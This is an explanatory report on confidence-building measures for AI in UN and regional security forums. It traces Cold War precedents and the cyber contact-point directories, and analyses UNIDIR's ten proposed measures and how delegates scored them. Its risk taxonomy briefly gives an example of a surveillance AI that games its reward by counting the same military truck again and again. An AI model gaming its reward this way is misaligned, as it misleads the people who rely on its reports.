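# Confidence-building measures for AI at the United Nations and in regional security bodies

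## What confidence-building measures are and which forums agree them

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step by which states reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended war. Examples include telling neighbouring states about a large military exercise six weeks ahead and installing a hotline between two governments. UNODA, the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines CBMs as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust between countries. CBMs reduce the risk that one side misreads the other, but they do not address the causes of a conflict. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that include Russia and the United States, gives an example of such a misreading in *Counting weapons, building peace* (2026). In 1983, the Soviet Union thought a NATO exercise might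 be cover for a nuclear strike and raised its alert levels.

Since 2023, diplomats at the UN and in regional security bodies have discussed whether confidence-building measures could also work for artificial intelligence. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the kind of accident they have in mind, in which a drone strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment because its AI has failed. Her later study, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, which draws on a May 2024 workshop with states, found growing calls for such measures but no advanced talks among states about their content.

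Confidence-building measures are voluntary in the sense that states choose whether to accept them and no court enforces them. Once a state has accepted a measure, however, other states expect it to comply. Diplomats call such a commitment politically rather than legally binding. Puscas notes that governments that abruptly abandoned long-standing practices have met stern political reactions.

### Transparency, cooperation and constraint

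Puscas sorts CBMs by what states do under them. Under transparency measures, states share information. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, declare their vaccine production facilities. Under cooperation measures, states act together or keep a communication channel open, as when OSCE states each name a contact point for cyber security. Under constraint measures, states limit a capability or a behaviour. In 1986, 35 states agreed to hold no exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless they had forecast it two years ahead.

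The types overlap. A duty to announce troop movements also discourages unannounced ones, so one could call it a constraint. Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if its wording sets a limit. By that test, constraints are the rarest type in multilateral forums, and states have agreed them more often in bilateral and regional talks. A measure's type can also depend on how states carry it out. A government that publishes how its lawyers review AI-enabled weapons is being transparent, and if it then trains other countries' reviewers, it is also cooperating.

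Other lists group the measures differently. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, for example, has five categories and includes measures ranging from hotlines between heads of state to joint sports events and covers for ships' gun barrels.

### Cold War origins

The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958 ended without a conclusive result. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the subject urgent. The United States proposed direct links between capitals to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva that December, according to the historical note that accompanies the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on the hotline. The American and Soviet representatives on the committee signed the agreement six months later. The proposal thus began in a multilateral body, but only the United States and the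 Soviet Union were parties to the agreement.

The hotline was a teleprinter link that ran by telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side supplied the other with four sets of its own equipment so that messages could arrive in the sender's language. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the hotline to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

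Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, American and Soviet ships bumped one another and aircraft made threatening passes. The agreement, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarises it, barred simulated attacks on the other side's ships and asked for three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger navigation. The two sides were to report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review the agreement. It did not limit the size or weaponry of either navy. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he had a stake in the accord and gave no figures. Other governments copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with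 Moscow.

The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language with *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE. Its 35 signatories, including the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states, undertook to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. The 21-day notice period was a compromise, as a declassified paper from the US Department of State (2014) records a proposal for 60 days and a reply that five would be enough. According to the paper, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the measures to be voluntary, though the Act's text uses "will" where it could have used "may".

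In practice, states fell short of the text. Wolfgang Richter's OSCE article *Early Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* reports that states announced 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986. Observers attended 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. Richter, a retired colonel who once advised Germany's mission to the OSCE, calls this limited and selective.

The same 35 states adopted tighter, politically binding rules by consensus in the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (US Department of State, 1986). The threshold for notice fell to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, and the notice period doubled to 42 days. States had to invite observers once an exercise reached 17,000 troops. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other state had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours but did not have to accept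 more than three inspections a year.

There is a long-standing dispute over whether such measures create confidence or depend on it. Richter leans towards the second view, noting that the conference argued for a year and a half over whether to adopt declarations or concrete measures, and made a breakthrough only when Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. The OSCE argues that the process "does not require trust to begin", and points to Bosnia and Herzegovina, where soldiers from opposing sides began inspecting each other's sites in 1996, soon after the war. But those inspections served a peace accord with binding ceilings on weapons, which goes well beyond a voluntary measure. The hotline is better evidence for the OSCE's view, because two hostile governments agreed to it within months of nearly going to war, and it required very little of either.

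### Why software is harder to count

The Helsinki and Stockholm rules were based on numbers of troops, tanks, aircraft sorties and days of notice, most of which an outsider could check. A Stockholm inspection team had at most four members and 48 hours to inspect from the ground or the air. With maps, cameras and binoculars, they could judge whether a division was on the move.

Inspectors visiting an airfield could count its drones, but they could not tell from the outside whether the drones' software picks targets or only holds a course, and an update could change what it does the day after they left. It is also unclear what they should count. Participants in UNIDIR's 2024 workshop pointed out that AI has no agreed definition and is not a single capability, and much of the technology has both civilian and military uses. Cyber security poses a similar problem. According to the think tank interface,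 states misread one another in cyberspace partly because incidents are hard to attribute, false-flag operations are possible and the technology changes quickly.

Where outsiders cannot observe what states are doing, states have to report on themselves, and the record of self-reporting is mixed. Puscas writes that states have submitted their forms under the Biological Weapons Convention rarely and inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the larger and more persistent cause. An incorrect entry may result from haste or confusion between ministries, but it can still add to the suspicion that the forms are meant to remove.

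CBMs for AI are still possible. Workshop participants observed that states had developed measures for outer space without ever defining a space weapon. The two oldest agreements in this history also contained no troop thresholds. The hotline agreement opened a communication channel, and the Incidents at Sea agreement regulated conduct that any captain could see. The difficulty with software mostly affects measures that need a threshold or an inspection, and it affects measures that only require communication, such as hotlines, the least.

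### Who can agree what

UNIDIR, an autonomous institute in Geneva that relies on voluntary funding, can study a measure and bring diplomats together to discuss it, but its reports do not bind states. Puscas offers her own list of possible measures for AI to prompt discussion and says it need not reflect a UNIDIR position. Eight European governments, South Korea and Microsoft fund the institute's work on AI, so its research is closer to that of Western think tanks than the UN name might suggest. But its workshop drew delegates from every UN regional group.

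The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, decides by vote, so a single objector cannot block a resolution. In October 2026 it adopted a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1, with only the United States against, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Such texts then go to the full Assembly, whose resolutions on CBMs are recommendations. A resolution of December 2024, which UNODA (2025) quotes in a letter to governments, "invites" states to submit information on their conventional-arms CBMs "on a voluntary basis". The Assembly also encourages bilateral and regional CBMs, but "with the consent and participation of the parties concerned", in the words of a United Nations report. It can also create reporting mechanisms, such as the UN Register of Conventional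 Arms, which it established by a 1991 decision and to which states report their arms imports and exports.

The Assembly can also create a group of governmental experts (GGE), in which government-appointed experts study a question and normally report by consensus. One such group, set up by a 2010 Assembly resolution, agreed a report on CBMs for outer space in 2013.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, also works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, because of this rule, a conference in November 2026 agreed to two more years of discussion instead of the negotiations that seven countries had proposed. An advantage of consensus is that the states that build the weapons have at least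 acquiesced to any text that is adopted, whereas a majority vote in New York can pass without their agreement.

Regional bodies adopt measures for their own members. The OSCE does so by consensus, and its Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules, applies to all 57 participating states. Delegates at the UNIDIR workshop disagreed about whether measures for AI should start at the regional level. Some pointed to cyber security, where regional CBMs had worked well. Others feared that small groups would settle on local ideas of risk that could not later be made universal.

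### How far a measure has got

A measure can appear in many documents without any government acting on it, so it helps to divide its progress into five stages. To illustrate them, suppose that states set up AI incident contact points. Each defence ministry names an office, open day and night, that a neighbouring state can call when an AI-enabled drone crosses the border, to ask whether the crossing was intentional.

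| Stage | What has happened to the AI incident contact point |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A researcher or a single government has published the idea. |
| Discussed by states | Delegations have responded to it in a meeting, favourably or not. |
| Named in an agreed text | A resolution or consensus report encourages states to name contact points. |
| Adopted as a commitment | The members of a forum have decided that each of them will name one. |
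| Carried out | Governments have sent in names and numbers, and someone answers the calls. |

UNIDIR can propose the contact point on its own and host a discussion of it, but anything beyond that needs a decision by states. The verb usually shows whether a text adopts a measure or only names it. Wording such as states "are invited to consider" a contact point does not oblige any government to act. States that agree they "will" nominate one have made a commitment, which is why the choice of "will" at Helsinki mattered.

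Two texts at the same stage can carry different weight. The First Committee can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so its resolution could name the contact point even if the states whose drones are most likely to stray objected. A CCW report could not, because it needs consensus. Measures can also skip a stage. The hotline went from an American working paper to a signed agreement in half a year, without a multilateral text recommending it first.

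States do not always use the measures they adopt, as the Helsinki manoeuvres and the biological weapons forms both show. For the contact point, evidence of use would be a directory with entries in it, a successful test call or, best of all, a real incident in which one government called another. If only 30 members of a 57-state body have filed a number, the measure has been carried out only in part, and the number needed in a crisis may be one of the 27 missing.

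## How cyber measures moved from proposal to use

States have already taken a similar contact point, for cyberattacks rather than stray drones, through all five stages. Since 2012 the OSCE, the Organization of American States (OAS) and the UN have each agreed on a list of confidence-building measures for cyber security, and each now keeps a directory of officials other governments can contact during an attack. Diplomats who want measures for AI cite this precedent more than any other. From the start of talks to the first reported use of the contacts in a real incident, the OAS took about five years, the OSCE about eight and the UN more than a decade.

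### The OSCE and the OAS

The OSCE's Permanent Council set up a working group on cyber measures in 2012. The Council adopted eleven measures in Decision 1106 of 2013 and five more in Decision 1202 of 2016. They range from exchanging views on threats to the responsible reporting of software flaws. In 2017 the states decided to add no more for the time being and to carry out the sixteen they had. In *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study for the think tank interface, Pleil (2025) examined what governments had done about each measure.

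Most of the OSCE's sixteen cyber measures are worded as voluntary, so each government decides how much to share. The wording on contact points is firmer. States "will nominate" a contact and must report any change within thirty days. Even so, only about 60% had nominated one by 2015. The OSCE secretariat then spent years on outreach. It began testing the contacts in 2016, arranged visits between governments and has held a meeting of contacts every year since 2019. By December 2025, all but one of the 57 states had named a contact.

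Other OSCE measures have fared less well. Nine years after states agreed to encourage the reporting of software flaws, few have a national policy on it. Under another measure, states were to share their definitions of cyber terms and eventually try to write a common glossary. Serbia led the work on sharing definitions and collected more than 2,000 terms, but the project has since dropped the common glossary because the definitions reflect political differences that nobody expects to settle. Cyber measures went ahead without agreed definitions, which suggests that AI measures could too.

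In the Americas, the OAS set up a working group in April 2017 under its committee against terrorism. In 2018 the members agreed to share their national cyber policies and to name a contact at the political level. They added contacts in foreign ministries in 2019. The directory of contacts moved to a secure web portal in 2021, and by 2025 it held 84 policy contacts, 22 of them in foreign ministries. The list of measures had grown to eleven by 2022. One measure from that year, under which states would develop and share scales for rating the severity of cyber incidents, had not started when Pleil wrote. The OAS members, too, have agreed to stop adding measures and work through the existing ones.

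### The UN's longer route

Cyber security reached the General Assembly with a draft resolution in 1998, according to UNIDIR's *Existing and potential threats* (2026). For most of the next two decades, groups of governmental experts from 15 to 25 states did the work. Their 2010 report was the first to reach consensus, and it recommended that states exchange views on the use of information and communications technology (ICT, the UN's term for the field) in conflict. The 2013 report mentioned national contact points, and the 2015 report proposed a directory of them.

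Seven years passed before a working group open to all UN members took up the proposal in 2021. Dominioni (2026) traces the group's work in *Confidence-building measures*, a chapter in a UNIDIR book on the talks. The chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, steered delegates towards contact points from the start, and two of the five questions he circulated before the first session were about them. Some states worried about sovereignty and misuse, and others about cost or overlap with regional directories. The group therefore agreed in 2022 only to create a directory, and left its rules until 2023. UNODA invited nominations on 8 January 2024 and opened the directory on 9 May, by which time 92 states had named a contact.

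By then the directory was the first item on a list of voluntary global measures. The group agreed on four in 2023 and four more in 2024. The other seven cover dialogue, the sharing of national policies, joint work on CBMs, cooperation on capacity-building, training, the protection of critical infrastructure, and partnerships with companies. The group finished in July 2025 and handed its work to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its organisational session in March 2026.

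| Step | OSCE | OAS | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks begin, or an expert group first recommends contact points | 2012 | 2017 | 2013 |
| States decide to create them | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |
| First test or exercise | 2016 | 2019 | 2024 |
| First reported use in a real incident | during the Covid-19 pandemic | 2022 | by early 2025, amid complaints |

The UN had a working directory nine years after one was proposed, eleven years after contact points were first mentioned, and 26 years after the first draft resolution on the subject. Later adopters can go faster. The West African bloc ECOWAS spent about two years on workshops, adopted three cyber measures at the end of 2024, and had contacts from all twelve members within a year. It was copying measures that others had tried, and it had foreign funding and a study visit to the OSCE. An AI measure modelled closely on the cyber directory might also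 move quickly, but one with no model would probably move at the UN's pace.

### How the directory works

A government can nominate two kinds of contact for the UN directory. Technical contacts usually work in the national computer emergency response team, which handles cyberattacks, and diplomatic contacts usually work in the foreign ministry. Most participating states have named both. UNODA keeps the names on a password-protected website and reminds governments every year to update them.

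Suppose a hospital network fails and its technicians trace the attack to servers in another country. The contact for the victim's country looks up their counterpart in the directory, then phones or emails, giving their own name and employer. They describe the incident, ask for information, and say how urgent the matter is. They also propose a channel for further messages and an agency to handle the case. The counterpart can answer at once or promise to look into it and estimate how long that will take. The messages do not pass through the directory. Both sides are supposed to keep the exchange confidential and to tell third parties only if the other agrees.

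The OAS procedure is much the same, except that callers also state that they are invoking the OAS measure. Its members have agreed that such a call is not an accusation, since attackers often route their traffic through uninvolved countries. The OSCE has gone furthest in standardising the messages, with nine templates for requests, such as those for information or consultations. It also has a secure network between capitals that it already used for military notifications. At the UN, states are still discussing the secretariat's draft template, and they insist that using a template must remain optional.

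Contact lists go out of date as officials change jobs. UNIDIR's *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building* (2023), which contributed to the directory's design, recommended regular requests for updates and described the "ping" tests that some organisations run to measure how quickly contacts respond. UNODA now sends a ping every six months. Dominioni reports that contacts have 24 hours to confirm receipt, while Pleil, relying on UNODA's user guide, says they have 48.

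A reply to a ping shows only that someone reads the inbox. Exercises come closer to testing whether that person could get an answer from their own intelligence service in the middle of the night. Over four days in March 2025, UN contacts practised the diplomatic and technical roles in a simulated incident, with scenarios for different time zones. The OSCE's harder tests give contacts 48 hours to deal with a fictional cross-border attack.

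### Use in real incidents

The best-documented cases come from the OSCE. The Czech Republic used the network during the pandemic to warn other members of attacks on hospitals. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident. Germany has shared details of major attacks since May 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These include the 2023 attack on an IT provider for local councils in North Rhine-Westphalia. Pleil cites the Conti ransomware campaign of 2022 as a notable case for the OAS contacts in the Americas. Chile has said its contacts answer other states' queries and ask for information on attacks.

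These cases show that the networks function, but they are weak evidence that contact points prevent conflict. The Czech and German messages were useful warnings to fellow members, but confidence-building measures exist for cases where one state suspects another of an attack. The OSCE has a separate measure for such cases, which lets the suspecting state ask for consultations before it retaliates. Germany and Switzerland developed the procedure and states rehearsed it in 2024 and 2025, but no state had used it in a real case by the end of 2025. The secretariat does not track how states use the directory, so some exchanges may never have become public.

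Governments have also used the UN directory, though the public evidence consists mainly of complaints. In December 2024, France warned other states not to exploit or overuse it. Two months later, Germany, also speaking for France, objected to a stream of identical requests about an alleged attack, which it said seemed to be "aiming at spamming our cybersecurity agencies". Pleil does not name the sender. A hotline may produce mistrust if either side can flood it with accusations. In its final report, the working group responded by asking that technical requests be "factual and objective in nature".

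### Uptake, and the biological weapons forms

In July 2025 the UN's disarmament chief said more than 115 states were participating, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). Pleil gives about 120, with some 300 contacts between them. By either count, more than 70 of the UN's 193 members had not named a contact. In 2024, between 60 and 70% of the contacts on the list answered the pings. If the rate was the same across states, the first test reached 55 to 65 of the 92 governments that had signed up by the launch, or roughly three in ten UN members. Pleil classes the measure as "widely implemented", which seems generous. But the OSCE also had about 60% participation two years after its decision, and almost all its states eventually joined.

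The usual cautionary example for voluntary measures is the Biological Weapons Convention, under which states file forms inconsistently. Puscas attributes this to a shortage of trained staff and, more often, to unwillingness. Both causes also appear in the cyber record, but they affect different measures.

The gaps in the directory are more likely due to a shortage of people than a wish for secrecy, because naming a contact reveals almost nothing. Pacific island states, Ghana and Laos told the working group that taking part depends on training and resources. Vanuatu later told the Global Mechanism, according to a United Nations transcript, that small administrations must run the UN directory and every regional channel "often through the same handful of officials". It asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose. A separate AI directory would give these officials another channel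 to run.

States have been reluctant to take part in cyber measures that involve disclosing information, as the biological forms do. Governments can publish their answers to a UNIDIR survey on how they carry out the UN's cyber recommendations, but by late 2025 only the Czech Republic had done so. A few delegations proposed that states be more open about their cyber capabilities, but Dominioni found that no others supported the idea. The directory also has a check that the biological forms lack, a ping that reveals a dead email address within six months.

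None of the UN's eight cyber measures or the OSCE's sixteen is a constraint. Pleil adds that states have adopted cyber CBMs without any dedicated means of verification. The cyber precedent therefore supports proposals for AI contact points or policy exchanges, but not proposals to limit what AI systems may do.

### Where AI fits

The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) treats AI as a threat. States noted that language models had made malicious activity easier, for example through AI-generated malware and deepfakes, and that AI could both create vulnerabilities and help to fix them. They also stressed that AI systems and their training data need to be secured. The section on confidence-building measures does not mention AI, even in its list of proposals that had only partial support. In terms of the five stages, AI-enabled cyber threats have reached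 an agreed text, but that text does not include even a proposal for an AI-specific confidence-building measure.

The Global Mechanism has two standing groups, one for specific security challenges and one for capacity-building. Its founding text also lets it create temporary groups on particular topics, which could include AI if states agreed by consensus. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism on ICT* records that a speaker listed AI among the threats that call for confidence-building measures. At the first substantive session, in July 2026, Russia's priorities were legally binding agreements and improvements to the directory, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that follows the talks.

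The directory covers ICT incidents whatever tool the attacker used, so a government could already use it to call about malware that an AI wrote, or about tampering with the data that trains a hospital's diagnostic system. The measure on sharing national policies is broad enough to include policies on the security of AI systems. The directory may not help with a stray drone, because the people listed in it work in cyber response teams and foreign ministries and may have no line to the air force that launched it. The working group's remit was also limited to ICT threats, and some states would probably object to extending it to weapons.

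The history of the list suggests that supporters of AI measures should tie their proposals to measures states have already agreed. Dominioni writes that states blocked new ideas because they disliked anything intrusive and, once they had a list, preferred carrying it out to lengthening it. France, South Africa, South Korea and others argued in 2025 that more unimplemented measures would weaken the existing ones. Exercises and communication checks had little support when delegates first raised them, but states later accepted them as ways to make the directory work better. By the same logic, a ninth measure on AI would meet resistance, but states might readily accept an AI-enabled attack as the scenario for the next directory exercise.

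## UNIDIR's ten suggested measures and how states scored them

In December 2022, UNIDIR began a project on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the institute, published a framing paper that month, a taxonomy of risks in October 2023 and, in July 2024, a report suggesting ten measures. Delegates from a group of states had scored the measures at a closed workshop. The scores are unusually specific, since governments mostly offer only general support for CBMs on AI, but their decimal points make them look more reliable than they are.

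### How the project began

In the framing paper, Puscas argued that a blanket ban on AI was unrealistic and that existing efforts left a gap. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons covered only one kind of military AI. Most governments had not published an AI strategy, and few had one for defence. None of this settled what states should do if a combat drone mistook civilian buses for military vehicles, or if an air defence system fired at a harmless object.

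AI that works as designed can also cause trouble. Puscas noted that clashes in disputed territory rarely grow into wars, because commanders usually look for a way to de-escalate. But an automated system may respond immediately, or in a way that an experienced officer would not. Armed forces that fear falling behind may also cut testing short and field a system too early.

Puscas wrote that states could start with either a narrow problem, such as keeping AI out of nuclear operations, or a broad one, such as protecting AI systems against hackers, and add more measures as trust grew. The project covered only military AI at this point. By 2024 she had widened it to AI in international security generally, which is why the final list includes civilian items such as university research.

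In 2022 the named funders of the programme behind the project were five European governments and Microsoft. France, Norway, the United Kingdom and South Korea had joined by 2024. The United States, China and Russia are not among the named funders, although the institute as a whole has other donors.

Much of the research behind the project is also Western. For the taxonomy, Puscas interviewed seven experts, including Helen Toner and Andrew Lohn, who have both written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She also drew on work from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. States from other regions gave their views mainly at the workshop, after the list of measures had been written.

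### Six kinds of risk

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) sorts the dangers into two groups of three. The first covers weaknesses in the technology and in how people use it.

- **Safety risks** are failures that nobody intended. A program trained on thousands of pictures of ships may miss a ship in bad weather. A surveillance system that earns a reward for every military truck it detects may learn to circle the same truck and count it repeatedly.
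- **Cybersecurity risks** come from attackers, who may copy a model, corrupt its training data or slow it until it is useless. They can make a drone misidentify targets without touching the drone, by breaking into the model at the company that built it.
- **Human–machine interaction risks** arise when the technology works but people trust it too much or too little. Puscas (2023), in *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a short version of the study, gives the example of American Patriot missile batteries that hit friendly forces in the early 2000s. The system did not fail technically, but its operators relied on it too heavily and its interface was poor.

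The second group covers what AI could do to relations between states.

- **Miscalculation risks** arise when AI gives leaders a false picture of an opponent. In many states, 80 to 90% of intelligence work uses open sources, and AI can both summarise these badly and fill them with fakes.
- **Escalation risks** are risks that a dispute widens or intensifies. This can happen by accident, when a weapon misfires, or inadvertently, when a state does something it considers harmless and its opponent considers it intolerable.
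- **Proliferation risks** concern the spread of weapons. AI can help people to design toxic molecules or write malware, and AI software itself costs little to copy and adapt once someone has developed it.

The categories overlap, and one incident scenario in the full study involves several of them. An AI-run air defence system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack. The system, which can respond within eight seconds, starts to launch interceptors. Other states' early-warning systems detect the interceptors, and those states may order a counterattack.

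Scenarios like this help show which measures might work. Nobody could use a hotline in the first eight seconds, though a call might still stop the counterattack. In a more extreme version, an autonomous nuclear launcher with corrupted software mistakes another country's rocket test for an attack. Advance notice of the test would help only if a human could still stop the launcher from firing, so limiting its automation is the more obvious remedy.

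Puscas meant the taxonomy to give diplomats a common vocabulary, reasoning that states cannot agree on how to reduce risks they describe differently. It does not recommend any measures.

### The ten measures

Puscas describes her list as deliberately mixed. Some measures are narrow and others very broad. Six of the ten come with two options for carrying them out, for a total of sixteen options.

Three of the measures start with domestic action. States without a national AI strategy could publicly commit to writing one, and states could share advice on how to do it. States could also promote civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity, either by supporting their own universities or through Track II exchanges, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries. Finally, they could act against the spread and deliberate misuse of AI by tightening domestic controls or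 by bringing experts together to raise AI risks in other disarmament bodies, such as the meetings on biological weapons.

Four more measures involve exchanges. Technical experts could work out common definitions and standards for AI safety, through working-level contacts or in a new international forum. Governments could publish lessons from testing AI systems. They could also explain how their lawyers check whether an AI-enabled weapon is lawful, or pay to train other countries' reviewers. Lastly, officers from different armed forces could meet, perhaps once a year, to compare doctrines and rules of engagement. They would work through scenarios that might escalate, such as an encounter involving autonomous systems, or discuss the risks of military AI used outside weapons.

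Two of the remaining measures could limit what states do, and they are the only two of the ten that could count as constraint measures under Puscas's test, which looks at the wording. Under the first, states would identify the uses of AI that carry high or unacceptable risk and agree on principles for them, for example in a joint declaration, which could include refraining from using AI in some contexts. The second is a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, with "rules of the road" and red lines for deployment. The tenth suggestion is a group of governmental experts, set up for example by the General Assembly, to work out CBMs for AI.

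The list leaves out several measures with a long record elsewhere. It has no hotline, directory of contact points or provision for announcing AI-enabled exercises, although contact points are the cyber measure that states have taken furthest. In the framing paper, Puscas had described a proposal by the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea accord. The 2024 list has counterparts to the proposal's rules of behaviour and talks between armed forces, but not to its provision for sharing information about deployments. Puscas also mentions an incident-reporting mechanism that states might try early on, but the list includes incident reporting only as a topic for unofficial experts. No measure is devoted to human–machine interaction, one of her six kinds of risk.

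### The workshop and its scores

The delegates at UNIDIR's May 2024 workshop met under the Chatham House Rule, so Puscas reports what people said without naming them or their countries. They scored each option twice on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high), first for acceptability, meaning political feasibility, and then for impact, meaning how much good it would do. Puscas published the averages.

| Measure | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
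|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | Publicly commit to writing one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| | Share best practices on writing them | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Definitions and standards for AI safety | Working-level exchanges between experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | New international forum or mechanism | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish how reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| | Fund training for reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
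| Military-to-military dialogues | Discuss scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Discuss uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Civilian research on safety and cybersecurity | Support research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Track II exchanges | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Measures for particular applications | Agree principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Measure for autonomous weapons | Code of conduct | 3.0 | 3.2 |
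| Testing and evaluation | Publish best practices | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Non-proliferation and misuse | Strengthen domestic controls | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| | Convene experts across disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Expert group on CBMs for AI | Establish a GGE | 2.5 | 2.7 |

A public commitment to write a national AI strategy got the highest score for acceptability, but delegates rated its likely impact lower. Puscas suggests that states see a real need, since many still lack a strategy, and that making the commitment is politically easy. She also writes that such strategies do not in themselves build trust between adversaries, open a channel of communication or settle how states would handle an incident. The measure applies only to states without a strategy, so delegates whose countries already had one could give it a high score without accepting any new obligation.

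Agreed principles for high-risk uses got the highest score for impact, 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. Military talks about escalation, which would address some of the same dangers, scored well on both. Puscas attributes the difference to what each option would require of a government. Principles would probably end up in a politically binding document, while officers can discuss a scenario without signing anything.

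The proposed expert group came last on both scales, with an average acceptability score of 2.5, midway between "low" and "moderate". The other option that would create a new body, an international forum on AI safety, was the second least acceptable. Delegates preferred working-level contacts on AI safety to a new forum and scored Track II exchanges higher still, so they did not object to the subject itself. Puscas suggests that governments feared duplicating existing talks and that small delegations lacked the staff to attend more.

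Delegates rated paying for training in legal reviews as more acceptable (3.3) than publishing their own review procedures (3.0). States were similarly reluctant to disclose information on cyber security. But publishing lessons from testing scored 3.5, so delegates did not reject all openness. A government can describe its testing practices in general terms, but an account of its legal reviews may invite questions about particular weapons.

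The scores suggest a trade-off between acceptability and impact, and delegates seem to have found it easiest to accept the measures that would change relations between states the least. Six options scored higher for acceptability than for impact, and most of these are things a government can do alone or leave to its scientists. Nine scored higher for impact, including the joint principles, the code of conduct and both proposals for new bodies.

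### How far to trust the numbers

Puscas calls the results illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently. She does not give the number of respondents, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. If 20 delegates voted, one who moved from "moderate" to "high" would raise an average by 0.05, so two such delegates would account for the gap between 3.4 and 3.5. The gap between national strategies (3.7) and the expert group (2.5) is much less sensitive to individual votes, because closing it would take a shift of about 24 points, or more than one point per delegate.

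The scores suggest that delegates liked most of the list and were cool towards new institutions. Most of the gaps are small. When the two scores for each option are added together, nine of the sixteen options total between 6.7 and 7.0. Puscas finds a "strong preference" for high-risk areas such as military exchanges and non-proliferation, but the military talks totalled 6.9, only slightly more than sharing advice on national strategies (6.8) and publishing test practices (6.7).

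An average also doesn't show how divided respondents were. An option can average 2.5 because every delegate is lukewarm or because half give it 4 and half give it 1. According to Puscas, some respondents gave high scores to new international mechanisms, and not all participants considered such mechanisms impractical. If the supporters were a large bloc of states, the First Committee might still pass a resolution to create an expert group by majority vote.

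The missing breakdown by state matters most for measures that depend on particular countries. Talks on escalation between armed forces are most useful when the two sides might fight each other, but Puscas does not disclose whether the United States, China or Russia attended or how they voted. An average of 3.4 would be encouraging if it included rival nuclear powers, but would mean much less if it came from states with no serious military rival. Similarly, governments that expect to receive training for legal reviewers have a different reason to approve of it than governments that expect to pay for it.

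UNIDIR also chose the options, and delegates could not add their own, so the survey has no scores for measures such as an AI contact point or a duty to announce exercises. Some options combine several ideas. A delegate who wanted to identify high-risk uses but not give any of them up, for example, could not have expressed that with a single score.

Even the impact scores are diplomats' forecasts about measures that nobody had tried. The delegates were at a workshop on confidence-building and risked nothing by approving of it, which may partly explain why the options average just over 3.2 on both scales. Feasibility may also have influenced some delegates' impact scores. Puscas reports a comment that most of the measures were desirable in theory and that the answers reflected what seemed feasible and useful at the time.

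### What the delegates argued about

Delegates repeatedly disagreed over whether to begin regionally or globally, though most thought the two levels could complement each other. One delegate asked whether the UN should be the main forum, since groups of states had already begun AI initiatives outside it. Others warned that a rule confined to some states would leave gaps, because malicious actors could "move to other countries that do not have constraints".

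Regional lists of cyber contact points did not stop the UN from creating its own directory, which casts doubt on the warning that local ideas of risk could never become common ones. But states can exchange contact points without agreeing on much about what the risks are. The warning may be more accurate for a declaration on unacceptable uses of AI, because a region that had negotiated its own wording might be unwilling to reopen it.

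In the debate over whether CBMs need an agreed definition of AI, the participants who cited outer space added that CBMs for space did not have to wait until it was fully militarised. A related proposal was that states should first explain how they see the dangers, until they reach a definition of risk that "is the same for everyone". That condition would be hard to meet, and the OSCE's cyber contact network worked without even a common glossary. States could also begin military talks or share test practices without agreed definitions, but they could hardly ban a use of AI that they had not defined.

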